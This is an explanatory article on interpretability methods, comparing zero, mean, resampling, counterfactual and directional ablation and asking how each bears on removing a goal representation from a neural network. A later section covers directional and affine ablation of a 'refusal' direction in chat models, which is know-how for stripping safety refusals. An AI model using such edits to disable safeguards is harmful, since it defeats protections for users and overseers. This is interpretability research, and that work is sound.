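# Zero, mean and resampling ablation as definitions of removing a representation

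## What does it mean to remove a representation?

In research on artificial neural networks, ablation means replacing part of a network's internal state during a run to remove what that part contributes. The researcher then compares the network's behaviour with and without the replacement. If a network stops recognising handwritten sevens after a researcher ablates one of its units, that is some evidence that the unit mattered for sevens. The replacement is usually zero, an average, or a value from another input, and the results can depend on which one the researcher uses. The choice is especially awkward when the representation is a goal, because a network without the goal and a network with a damaged version of it may both fail to reach the target.

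### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network is a calculation that runs in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by numbers called weights, adds up the products and often passes the sums through a simple function, such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are right, and the weights then stay fixed. Activations are the numbers the network computes along the way, and they change with the input. A unit, or neuron, is a place in the network where one activation is computed. In networks that process images, the units form grids called channels or feature maps, and each channel detects one pattern at every position in the image.

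Current language models are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of numbers) for every word or piece of a word in the text. Each layer updates this vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes it as the sum of the word's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. After three layers, the stream is x₃ = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₁) + f₃(x₂), where x₀ is the initial vector, fᵢ is the calculation of layer i, and xᵢ is the stream after that layer. A layer "reads" the stream by multiplying it by weights and "writes" to it by adding a result. What an early layer adds therefore stays available to every later layer, unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this.

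Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between words. A head computes a weight for each earlier word, reads from those words' streams according to the weights, and adds the result to the current word's stream. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, so an experimenter can replace the output of one head and leave the others in that layer unchanged. A component is any part that someone intervenes on in this way, such as a neuron, a channel, a head or the output of a whole layer.

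A component can also be a direction. A vector of a thousand numbers is an arrow in a thousand-dimensional space, and a concept may correspond to one direction in that space rather than to any single number. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers communicate, found that language models write features into small subspaces of the stream, which later layers read. One such subspace in GPT-2 has only three dimensions. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) builds a channel of this kind by hand. It installs an attention head that fires on a chosen word and writes along a private direction, and a unit in a later layer that reads that direction and pushes the output towards another chosen word. The direction represents something only because the head writes to it and the unit reads it.

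### Why every removal is a substitution

Suppose a later unit computes 2a + 3b − 10 and passes the result through a ReLU, and a researcher wants to know what the network does without the activation a. The sum still needs a value for a, so the researcher must supply one, called the baseline. The unit processes the baseline like any other value of a.

Setting an activation to zero can change a network's behavior even when the activation carries no information about the input. Suppose a unit computes 2a + 3b − 10 and switches on when the result is positive. If a is 5 on every ordinary input, the unit computes 3b and switches on whenever b is positive. Setting a to zero makes it compute 3b − 10, so it switches on only when b exceeds about 3.3. A network trained without a would presumably have learned a different constant in place of the −10, so replacing a with 5 imitates its absence here.

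The same reason applies in real networks, though they are less tidy. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes heads and neurons as reading from the stream through fixed linear maps, which stay the same when an experimenter intervenes. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the additive picture of the stream is an approximation, because it leaves out normalisation, which rescales the vector before a layer reads it. Removing a large contribution from the stream can therefore change the scale at which later layers receive everything else.

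A unit can be switched off in one narrow sense, by making its output zero, which has the same effect on the network as deleting it. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) did this in a small digit classifier by setting units' incoming weights to zero. This was enough because they had trained the network without biases (the added constants, like the −10 above). In a larger image network with biases, they had to set those to zero too. The equivalence is arithmetically exact, but it doesn't show whether the remaining network resembles one that training would have produced without the unit. That comparison is the one that matters when asking what a model would be like if it lacked something.

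### What a goal representation would be

Under the definition in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a policy (the rule by which an agent picks its actions) plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. A weaker definition is enough for ablation experiments, in which a goal representation is an internal state that causally directs behaviour towards an outcome. The causal requirement excludes, for example, a record of a target's location that a network might store but never use. Such a record would be information about the target without being part of a goal.

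Some agents receive their goal as an explicit input. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) studies such policies, written π(a | s, φ(g)), where the action a depends on the current state s and an encoding φ of the goal g. According to the paper, a good encoding keeps enough information for optimal behaviour and discards whatever is irrelevant to reaching the goal. The designer of such an agent knows where the goal enters. A learned goal representation is harder to work with because training does not label it, so somebody has to find it.

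*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network trained by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network have activations that mark the cheese's location. They replaced these activations with values from another maze. This changed the agent's most probable action at the fork between cheese and corner in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place in both. In their examples, the agent behaved as if the cheese were at its location in the other maze.

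That is decent evidence that the channels steer behaviour through the location of the cheese, but given the 11%, they also seem to carry something besides location. Moving the actual cheese steered the agent better than editing the channels did, so the network must have other cheese-seeking mechanisms that Mini and colleagues had not found.

But what exactly would a researcher be removing by ablating those channels? There are at least three candidates:

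- information about where the target is;
- the tendency to pursue it;
- the skill used in the pursuit, such as finding a way through corridors.

PlaNet, the agent that *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* uses as its illustration, shows how information, skill and tendency could be removed separately. It chooses actions using separate learned models of the current state, of how actions change that state, and of the expected reward, which correspond roughly to those three in that order. Flattening the reward model would leave the agent able to register its surroundings and predict what its actions will do, but with no preference among outcomes. If the state model were scrambled instead, the agent would keep its preference but could no longer identify its current state.

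A single network trained as one block need not have any such boundaries between its parts. The maze network's tendency to seek cheese may consist only of connections from the cheese's location to a choice of direction. If so, removing the location signal on every input stops the cheese-seeking behaviour, but the connections that make up the tendency remain and will act on any location that appears in those channels.

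### A missing goal and a corrupted one

A model that lacks a goal still acts coherently, but as if the outcome did not matter to it. Without the cheese goal, the maze agent should still walk down corridors instead of into walls, and it should still pursue its other goals, which probably means heading for the top-right corner. The cheese's location should not affect its route. An agent that avoids the cheese is not indifferent to it, because its route still depends on where the cheese is.

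A model with a corrupted goal can fail in several ways. It may competently pursue the wrong target, as the maze agent does when it heads for a location taken from another maze. It may pursue the right target erratically, setting off and turning back. Or it may break down and do nothing sensible. In all these cases the agent reaches the cheese less often, as it also does when it lacks the goal, so a researcher who measures only that rate can't tell a corrupted goal from a missing one.

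Corruption also comes in degrees, and increasing it does not obviously remove the representation. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) constructs an exact representation of the distance from each state to the goal, computed from the geometry of a navigation task, and then gradually adds noise to those distances. It measures the damage by how well the recovered distances still rank the states in the true order. Even with the most noise, the policy still receives a scrambled goal, and there is no particular reason why it should act like a policy to which the goal is irrelevant.

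The cleanest comparison would be with a model trained in the same way except that it never acquired the goal. Researchers rarely have such a model, so they need other tests to tell a missing goal from a corrupted one, and success rates alone are not enough.

### From brain lesions to ablation

Ablation is older than computers. In the early nineteenth century the French physician Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains to see which abilities they lost. According to *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?*, animals without a cerebellum lost coordination and balance, and animals without a cerebrum lost movement and judgment. In 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca linked speech to a region of the left frontal lobe by studying the damaged brain of a patient known as "Tan". In the twentieth century, memory was linked to the hippocampus through the patient H.M., who could form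 hardly any new memories after surgeons removed part of his temporal lobes. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* argues that this reasoning is strong because it is causal, but that it is only quasi-experimental because nobody can rule out problems the patient already had.

Neurologists also learned early that an injury to one part of the brain can cause loss of function in remote areas. Constantin von Monakow named this effect diaschisis in 1902. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, describe a case in songbirds. Switching off one forebrain region spoiled the song because a downstream area had depended on its background activity. The song came back once that area adjusted, and the region had not been supplying anything essential to it. In this respect the region resembles the activation stuck at 5. Quintana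 and colleagues call such a region permissive, as opposed to an instructive one that provides information the task uses.

In their own experiments, silencing the primary visual cortex of mice on a third of trials badly impaired the detection of faint patterns. When they silenced it for whole sessions, the mice largely recovered by the first full day, and the impairment returned when the silencing became intermittent again. They conclude that the visual cortex normally instructs the behaviour, though the mice can perform it without the visual cortex. Ablating a network with frozen weights resembles the brief silencing. The network cannot adjust, so an experimenter sees the loss of the component and the disturbance downstream together.

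Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, brought the term "ablation" into computing in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. He had in mind programs built from separate parts, where one could run the system without a part such as its cache. Many programs stopped working when a part was removed, and by the late 1980s methodologists were suggesting that in such cases one should replace a sophisticated part with a simple one. They treated replacement as a separate procedure from ablation, but the two are hard to distinguish in a trained network.

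Neural network research had its own tradition of removal in pruning, which *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) traces to work by Yann LeCun and colleagues in 1990. Pruning deletes weights or units to make a network smaller and reduce the compute it needs, while affecting its performance as little as possible. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) argues that pruning and ablation for insight have aims too different for their results to be meaningfully compared. It also criticizes the loose use of "ablation study", often for experiments that justify a new design feature after the fact.

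In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested how far image classifiers depend on single directions, meaning the activation of one unit or feature map, or of a linear combination of units. They removed units by clamping them to a fixed value, and found that accuracy dropped sooner in networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels than in networks that had learned real structure. They also compared two clamping values in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Clamping feature maps to their average over the training set reduced accuracy significantly more than clamping them to zero. They used zero in their remaining experiments, and noted that pruning research generally did the same.

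That was reasonable for their purpose, but it is a weak general argument for zero, because the less damaging replacement is the more faithful removal only if the component was doing little. Morcos and colleagues warned that the choice of value can matter a great deal, and that a value far outside a unit's usual range would probably hurt performance drastically.

Meyes and colleagues found that the effects of zeroing can vary widely between units. Their digit classifier had 20 units in its first hidden layer and an accuracy of about 95%. Removing one of those units lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing another lowered it by 1.4. Removing a third lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but improved recognition of the digit 5. Removing units in pairs did more harm than the separate removals added together, which points to redundancy, with one unit compensating when only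 the other was removed.

Early ablation work on transformers also used zero. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount that in 2019 Paul Michel and colleagues set the outputs of attention heads in the language model BERT to zero and found that most of its 144 heads contributed little. Kadem and Zheng explain that later researchers switched to averages to reduce the risk of producing activations that never occur in normal operation. Others used values from real runs on different inputs, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese channels. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) still lists zero ablation among the common methods, together with averages, added random noise and values from a different input.

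## What do zero, mean and resampling ablation put in its place?

All of these methods begin with an ordinary run of the network on an input x. When the run reaches the chosen component, the experimenter discards its activation, a(x), and puts another value there. The later layers then carry on from that value. The methods differ in what the value is:

- Zero ablation uses 0.
- Mean ablation uses m, the average of the activation over a chosen set of inputs.
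- Resampling ablation uses a(x′), the activation on another input x′ that the experimenter draws at random.
- Counterfactual ablation uses a(π(x)), the activation on a paired input π(x) that differs from x only in the feature under study.

If the activation is a vector, 0 means a vector of zeros, and m averages each of the vector's numbers separately.

Zero ablation needs no preparation. For mean ablation, the experimenter runs the network on all the reference inputs, averages the activations, and uses the same mean m in every test run. Resampling needs a second run for each test input to compute a(x′), and usually several draws of x′, because a single draw may be atypical. Counterfactual ablation also needs a second run, and someone has to construct the paired inputs.

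Papers use the term "resample ablation" differently. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, use it for a value taken from an altered version of the prompt (the text given to a language model), and so does *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call that counterfactual ablation and keep "resample" for values from independently drawn inputs. The distinction matters because a random input usually differs from x in many ways at once. Li and Janson also propose optimal ablation, which replaces the representation with the constant that keeps the model's outputs closest to the original outputs.

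### Mean ablation over altered prompts

Researchers replaced parts of a model's input with zeros, averages and random draws before they did the same inside networks. According to Li and Janson, many of these methods were first used to measure how much a model relies on those parts, such as the pixels of an image. Random redrawing of an input variable goes back at least to Leo Breiman's work in 2001. By 2018, Morcos and colleagues had replaced feature maps inside networks with their averages.

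Later work on language models took up the version in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, picks the name "Mary" to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They attributed most of this behavior to 26 attention heads. To check this, they ablated the other heads and tested whether the model could still do the task.

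Zero ablation gave them noisy results. They suspected that later parts of the network relied on the average output of the ablated components as a constant, like the activation stuck at 5 in the earlier example. So they replaced the outputs with their averages over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These sentences keep the grammar of the originals but have no single right answer. In the original sentences one name always appears twice, so an average over them would still signal that some name is repeated, which is a useful clue for the task. Mean ablation therefore also requires choosing which inputs to average over.

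Mean ablation can use one overall average or a separate average for each position in the text, because a language model computes a separate activation for every token (a word or piece of a word). *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) writes the per-position average as μₕ,ₜ, the average output of head h at position t. Averaging by position makes sense when the prompts share a layout, so that the same position always has the same role in the sentence. Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates and averaged within each template, because a position that holds a verb in one may hold a noun in another.

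*Thinking Sparks!* had no such templates, because it tested heads on competition mathematics, where prompts vary in length, meaning and stage of reasoning. In a pilot experiment, mean ablation lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, both for five heads associated with reasoning and for five heads from a comparison set. The main experiments therefore used zero ablation, as a deliberately aggressive test of turning a group of heads off completely. That is a sensible practical choice, but it doesn't make zero ablation a better approximation of a model without those heads.

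### Resampling as a test of irrelevance

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a method for testing explanations of how a network does a task, did much to popularise resampling. An explanation implies that certain activations could change without affecting the behaviour. Causal scrubbing replaces those activations with values from other inputs, then checks whether the network still performs as well.

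Suppose the explanation is that a component only detects whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. Then its activations on an input that begins with 5 and on one that begins with 8 should be interchangeable, whatever the other numbers are. If the explanation gives a component no role, its activation can be replaced with one from any input.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, prefers resampling ablation to zero and mean ablation because of how it interprets the claim that a component doesn't matter. On its interpretation, the network may need the component to produce values of the usual kind, but the task does not depend on which value goes with which input. Resampling tests this directly because, over many draws, the replacement values have the same distribution as the original ones. A stronger claim, that the network never uses the activation, could be tested by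 replacing the activation with an enormous number. That would wreck most networks, so the stronger claim is not useful.

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives an example in which the methods disagree. A network with three modules is trained with dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero. The network normally computes its answer from the first two modules, but when the second is zeroed, it uses the third instead and does almost as well. Zero ablation therefore makes the second module look unimportant, and so does mean ablation if the module's average output is zero. Resampling ablation replaces the module's output with its output on a different input. Because this value looks valid, the network uses it and performs worse.

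The appendix presents this as an argument for resampling, and it is a good one for testing whether the network uses the second module. In this example, though, zero ablation better shows what the network would do without that module. The question about a missing goal also asks what a network would do without something, so Redwood Research's argument does not automatically apply to it.

### The average and the deviation

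The methods are easier to compare after splitting the activation into two parts, as *Thinking Sparks!* does:

a(x) = m + d(x)

The activation on an input x is m + d(x), where m is the average activation over the reference inputs and d(x) is the deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation removes d(x) and leaves m. Resampling also leaves m but replaces d(x) with the deviation on another input x′, giving m + d(x′).

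Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an attention head that copies a name. Which name it copies varies from sentence to sentence, so that information is in the deviation from the mean, and mean ablation removes it. The head always outputs some name, so the average preserves that fact. Resampling would also preserve it, but the head would output a name from another sentence. Zero ablation would remove both the specific name and the information that the head outputs a name.

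Zeroing a component amounts to deleting it. Mean ablation amounts to deleting it and adding a fixed vector to the residual stream in its place, as García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) point out in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*. They used both equivalences to cut language models down to the parts that a single task needs, and removed up to 83% of the parameters.

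Resampling ablation runs the same network but gives one component a different input. The component's output no longer depends on the current input, but it still varies from run to run, so the component has to keep running and the result is not equivalent to a network without it.

### Total and partial ablation

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement value is independent of the input x, so that it gives no information about x. Zero and the overall mean qualify because they are the same for every input. Resampling qualifies because its replacement value comes from another input, x′, drawn independently of x. A resampled value can still contain a great deal of information about x′.

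In a partial ablation, the replacement can still depend on x. For example, adding random noise changes the value to a(x) + ε, where ε is a random number, usually from a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The new value still includes the original activation, and Redwood Research notes that the noise may have no effect if the activation is much larger. In language models, experimenters often add the noise to the initial vectors of the words instead, as Kevin Meng and colleagues did in 2022, which corrupts everything the network computes from those words.

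Counterfactual ablation is also partial, because the paired input π(x) is a modified copy of x, so a(π(x)) can contain information about whatever the modification left unchanged. For example, if x is a sentence about Mary, John and a store, π(x) may be about Gary, Nora and Naomi but still about a store. Li and Janson object that this leftover information may help the model with the task, so the ablation may understate how much the component contributes. By the same definition, the per-template averages that Wang and colleagues used are partial too, because they depend on x's template.

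The leftover information is a defect if the experimenter wants to measure everything a component contributes, because that requires removing all its information about the input. But the experimenter may want to remove only a goal, and the component that represents it may also carry facts about the surroundings that a model without the goal would still need. A partial ablation can leave those facts in place. They agree with what the rest of the network has computed from x, so later layers are less likely to receive contradictory signals.

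### A goal signal with two values

A small made-up network shows how differently these methods can behave. It has a goal signal g, which is 2 when no target is in view and 6 when one is. Each happens half the time. Two units read the signal:

- The pursuit unit computes ReLU(g − 3), and the agent pursues the target with that strength. It gives 0 when g is 2, and 3 when g is 6.
- The second unit computes ReLU(1 − g). It is silent on all natural inputs, because g is never below 1, but if it fires it disrupts the agent's actions.

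The average of g is 4, and the deviation is −2 or +2. The table gives the result of each replacement.

| Replacement | Value of g | Pursuit | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no target in view | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| None, target in view | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 on every input | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 4 on every input | 1 | 0 |
| Resampling | 2 or 6 at random | 0 or 3 at random | 0 |
| Fixed at 2 | 2 on every input | 0 | 0 |

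Zero ablation stops the pursuit, but it also activates the disruptive unit, so the agent acts erratically even in scenes without a target, where it has no goal. An experimenter who saw the agent fail to reach the target might mistake this erratic behavior for the loss of its goal.

Mean ablation makes the agent pursue weakly all the time, even when there is nothing to pursue. It replaces the signal with its average of 4, so the agent can no longer tell whether there is anything to pursue, and this average is above the threshold of 3. The resulting pursuit is 1, whereas the intact agent's pursuit averages 1.5 over all inputs. They differ because the ReLU makes pursuit a nonlinear function of the signal.

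Under resampling, the agent pursues at full strength half the time, whatever is in view. On half of all runs, the new value equals the old one and nothing changes. On another quarter, the agent ignores a target that is present, and on the remaining quarter it pursues one that is absent. Average pursuit is still 1.5, so a researcher who recorded only that number would find no effect. The goal machinery works normally throughout, but on the wrong information, as in the maze agent given activations from another maze.

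Adding noise to g would not remove the signal either, because the pursuit unit's average output would still be higher with a target in view than without one, however much noise the experimenter added.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a scale on which to compare these values. They take a pair of inputs, x and x′, that differ in one property. With c as the midpoint between the two activations and Δ = a(x′) − a(x) as the difference, a replacement v has the dose

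λ = 2(c − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 is the original value, 0 is the midpoint, and −1 is the value from the paired input. For the agent with a target in view, c is 4 and Δ is 2 − 6 = −4. Setting g to its mean is therefore a dose of 0, and setting it to 2 is a dose of −1. Setting g to 0 is a dose of −2, well past the value that means "no target". The disruptive unit starts to fire at a dose of −1.5, which no natural input reaches. When no target is in view, the original and paired values swap, so setting g to 0 is a dose of +2, which exaggerates the original signal.

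Experimenters who use a standard ablation on a real model do not choose the dose. Ahmad and colleagues studied how four language models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried slightly more than half of the effect. Zeroing these neurons gave a different dose for every pair of statements. Mean ablation gave a dose near 0 on average, but pairs whose activations differed only slightly could receive large doses.

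They also looked at 81 directions these neurons could influence. For 68 of them, the contribution to the answer changed roughly in a straight line as the dose went from +1 to −1, then levelled off beyond −1. In 52 of the 68, weakening the main signal made the direction support the correct answer more. Ahmad and colleagues argue that networks often seem to repair themselves after an ablation because the directions already responded to the signal in this way before anyone intervened. In the name-completion task Wang and colleagues had studied, seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the same pattern. Both tasks have one-word answers, so the straight line may not hold elsewhere. It doesn't hold in the made-up network, where pursuit goes from 3 to 1 to 0 over equal steps. Still, two ablations of the same component may be different doses on this scale, which would explain why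 they can disagree.

Fixing g at 2 gives no pursuit and no disruption. Any value from 1 to 3 would do the same, but the network itself produces 2 when it is not pursuing anything, so 2 is the signal's goal-inactive value. An experimenter could find it by recording g in scenes without a target, or get it through counterfactual ablation, by replacing g in each scene with its value in a copy without the target. If scenes without a target were instead given the value from scenes with one, g would become 6 and the agent would pursue at full strength with no target present.

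With g fixed at 2, the agent behaves as we would expect if it lacked the goal. But g is also 2 when no target is in view, so the agent may only be failing to register the target. The connection from g to pursuit is intact and would respond at once if g returned to 6. We cannot tell from pursuit alone which explanation is right. If the agent could also report what it sees, it would still report the target if it had only lost the goal, but not if it had failed to register the target.

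## Is zero the same as absence?

In the made-up network, the goal signal was 2 when there was nothing to pursue and never reached zero. Real networks can be like this too, because ordinary training does not require a signal to be zero when the thing it represents is missing. The later layers only have to respond correctly to whatever value the signal takes then.

### The same network with a different zero

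The unit described earlier computes 2a + 3b − 10, where a is 5 on every ordinary input. We can rewrite the network to compute a* = a − 5 in place of a, and change the unit to 2a* + 3b. The two networks give the same output for every input, because 2(a − 5) + 3b equals 2a + 3b − 10. But zero ablation changes the unit's value to 3b − 10 in the original network and leaves it at 3b in the rewritten one. Mean ablation gives 3b in both.

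In language models such as GPT-2, every term of the weighted sum that an attention head outputs includes the same constant vector, the value bias. The weights always add up to 1, so the bias adds the same constant to the head's output whatever the input is. Moving this constant from the head to the output of the whole layer leaves the model's behavior unchanged. TransformerLens, a software library for studying transformers, can do this automatically, and its *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* lists the operation as "value bias folding". Zeroing a head removes the constant only if it has not been folded, so two researchers could zero the same head in functionally identical models and get different results because one of them loaded the model with folding switched on.

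The choice of zero is only partly arbitrary. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when it is inactive, and many such neurons are inactive on most inputs. Some models normalise the residual stream by dividing it by its length measured from the origin, so shifting the whole stream would change the calculation. In one maze-solving agent, near-zero activity even marks an objective as finished. Zero can therefore be a component's inactive value, but researchers have to check whether this is true of the component they are studying.

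### A few very large constants

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that some models cannot function without a few nearly constant activations. When LLaMA2-7B, a language model from Meta, processes a short sentence, a middle layer's output contains about 40,000 activations with a median size of about 0.2. At most four are enormous, with the largest above 2,000. These always occur at the same two places in the vector, and only for the first word and the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly depend on the text. Over 100 long passages, the largest one averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141.

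Sun and colleagues set these few activations to fixed values at the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the run continue normally. They measured average accuracy on five sets of questions, and perplexity, which is 1 for a model that predicts every token with certainty and higher for worse predictions. The perplexities below are for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Model and measure | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
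|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, perplexity | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| LLaMA2-7B, accuracy | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, perplexity | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| LLaMA2-13B, accuracy | 71.94% | 37.50% | 71.92% |

With the activations set to zero, accuracy falls to roughly chance. As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of activations of about median size, and performance did not drop. This rules out the possibility that zeroing any four activations breaks the model. It's a weak control for the size of the change, though, because moving an activation from 0.2 to 0 changes it far less than moving one from 2,557 to 0.

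The collapse does not happen in every model. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much wider range of models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025). Zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity on WikiText only from 4.91 to 5.28 in Falcon-2-11B and from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. But perplexity rose from 9.07 to 6,249 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, from 4.99 to about 26 million in Mistral-7B, and from 6.40 to more than 10²⁴ in Gemma-7B. Setting the activations to their means did almost no harm in nearly all the models. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would collapse under zeroing.

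A model that guessed evenly among all its tokens would have a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary, which is about 256,000 for Gemma-7B. The zeroed Gemma-7B does far worse. It gives the correct tokens almost no probability, so it is actively wrong, and a model that merely lacked some information would do better.

The model probably uses these constants because the weights in an attention head have to add up to 1 even when the head has nothing useful to contribute. Many heads then put most of their weight on one uninformative token, usually the first, which researchers call an attention sink. Sun and colleagues found that attention concentrates on the tokens with massive activations, and that the heads read nearly the same thing from those tokens at every position. The sink therefore works like a constant added to the head's output. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey,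 cites further supporting experiments in which researchers gave a model trainable constants for this purpose and the attention moved from the first token to those constants.

Massive activations may be dispensable even where attention sinks are useful. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), changing how a model normalises its activations can eliminate the massive ones and leave the sinks, and the sinks disappear if the model has an explicit gate for reducing the output of attention heads. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) tested whether massive activations might be a side effect of attention and rejected this, partly because they appeared two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama.

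Sun and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models with extra constants built into each attention head, and these models never developed massive activations, though Owen and colleagues report that this does not work in every architecture. So a model can work well if it learned without massive activations, even though a model that learned to rely on them may collapse when they are set to zero. Zeroing them in LLaMA2-7B is therefore very weak evidence of what a LLaMA2-7B trained without them would be like.

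### When zero is the right choice

The same experiment can also be used to defend zero ablation. Two of the models cannot work without the massive activations, but someone who had tried only mean ablation would have seen no effect and might have concluded that they were unimportant. Mean ablation leaves the constant part of these activations in place, and measuring a component's total contribution requires removing that part too.

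Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, trained a three-layer transformer to continue sequences in which each vector is a multiple of the previous one plus a fixed vector. To test whether the attention heads in the middle layer were useful, they replaced the heads' outputs with averages over 1,000 samples. They avoided zero ablation in case the heads mainly added constants, following an argument by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. The model's mean squared error rose from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and they concluded that the heads' outputs do not depend much on the input and that the heads are "comparatively less useful".

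The first conclusion is reasonable, although the error doubled. The second doesn't follow, because the constants those heads add stayed in place and might be essential.

Removing a component's total contribution is usually the wrong way to remove a goal. If the component that carries the cheese's location in the maze agent also adds a constant that the agent needs to walk down corridors, zeroing the component will impair its ability to do so. A model that never acquired the goal would have got that constant elsewhere or learned to walk without it.

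### Removing one direction

The ablations so far have removed either a single number or the whole output of one part of the model. If a concept corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, a researcher will want to remove that direction and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. Directional ablation is designed to do this, and Andy Arditi and colleagues used it in 2024 to study chat models' refusal of requests.

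Let v be an activation vector and r the direction. Researchers often obtain r by averaging: r⁺ is the mean activation on inputs where the behaviour is present, r⁻ is the mean where it is absent, and r = r⁺ − r⁻. Any v splits into a part at right angles to r and a part along r. The part along r is the projection

proj_r(v) = αr, where α = (v · r)/(r · r)

and v · r is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching numbers. One can think of α as the amount of r in v. Setting α to zero gives directional ablation:

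v′ = v − proj_r(v)

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, object that this treats the origin as the place where the behaviour is absent, and that there is no justification for doing so. The usual level of most behaviours in a network isn't "none", they argue, and typical activations are often far from the origin. They propose measuring from a reference point v₀ instead. The displacement from that point is v − v₀, and removing its part along r gives

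v′ = v₀ + (v − v₀) − proj_r(v − v₀) = v − proj_r(v) + proj_r(v₀)

With r⁻ as the reference point, this becomes

v′ = v − proj_r(v) + proj_r(r⁻)

This method is called affine concept editing. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant. The constant here is the last term, which adds back the average amount of r in activations when the behaviour is absent.

Suppose a two-dimensional representation has a mean of r⁻ = (3, 1) without the behaviour and r⁺ = (5, 3) with it, so r = r⁺ − r⁻ = (2, 2). The coefficient along r, α, is (3×2 + 1×2)/(2×2 + 2×2) = 1 for r⁻ and 2 for r⁺. At the origin α is 0, which is as far below the "absent" level as the "present" level is above it.

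| Activation v | α before | Directional ablation | Affine correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), the mean without the behaviour | 1 | (1, −1) | (3, 1) |
| (5, 3), the mean with it | 2 | (1, −1) | (3, 1) |
| (6, 2), one input with it | 2 | (2, −2) | (4, 0) |

In the first row, the behaviour is already absent, so an edit that removes it should do nothing, and the affine correction does nothing. Directional ablation moves the activation to (1, −1), making the second number negative although it is positive in both means. A later unit that takes this number as input may then respond in a way unrelated to the behaviour. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, where the original value is +1 and the paired value is −1, directional ablation of an average activation with the behaviour is a dose of −3.

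As the third row shows, both edits preserve how this input differs from the average in directions perpendicular to r, so (6, 2) and (5, 3) end up in different places. If r⁻ has no component along r, the correction term is zero and the edits are identical.

### The model that produced nonsense

Marshall and colleagues tested the affine edit on refusal in ten language models. The clearest contrast in coherence came from Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention to look back at earlier text, as a transformer does. Directional ablation made it output jumbled digits, punctuation and word fragments, but with the correction term it wrote normal sentences. The researchers inspected the activation vectors and found that directional ablation was an undesirably strong intervention in this model, but not in Llama 2.

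This fits the geometry well. If the average without the behaviour is far from zero along r, moving every activation to zero along r shifts the activations a long way, and the correction prevents this. But the evidence comes from one model, with a single sample to illustrate the nonsensical output. Arditi and colleagues had shown that directional ablation could control refusal in a number of models, so it can't break models in general. Perhaps the average without refusal lies close to zero along r in those models, or perhaps the shift does them little harm.

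Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) later found in *COSMIC* that the better edit depends on the model. If either account of the geometry were right, the behaviour would change steadily with the strength of an edit, but in some models they found that it did not. They tested no recurrent models, so their results do not apply directly to RWKV. The results do suggest that correcting the origin may not be enough when the behaviour does not correspond to a single straight direction.

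### Erasing what a linear classifier can read

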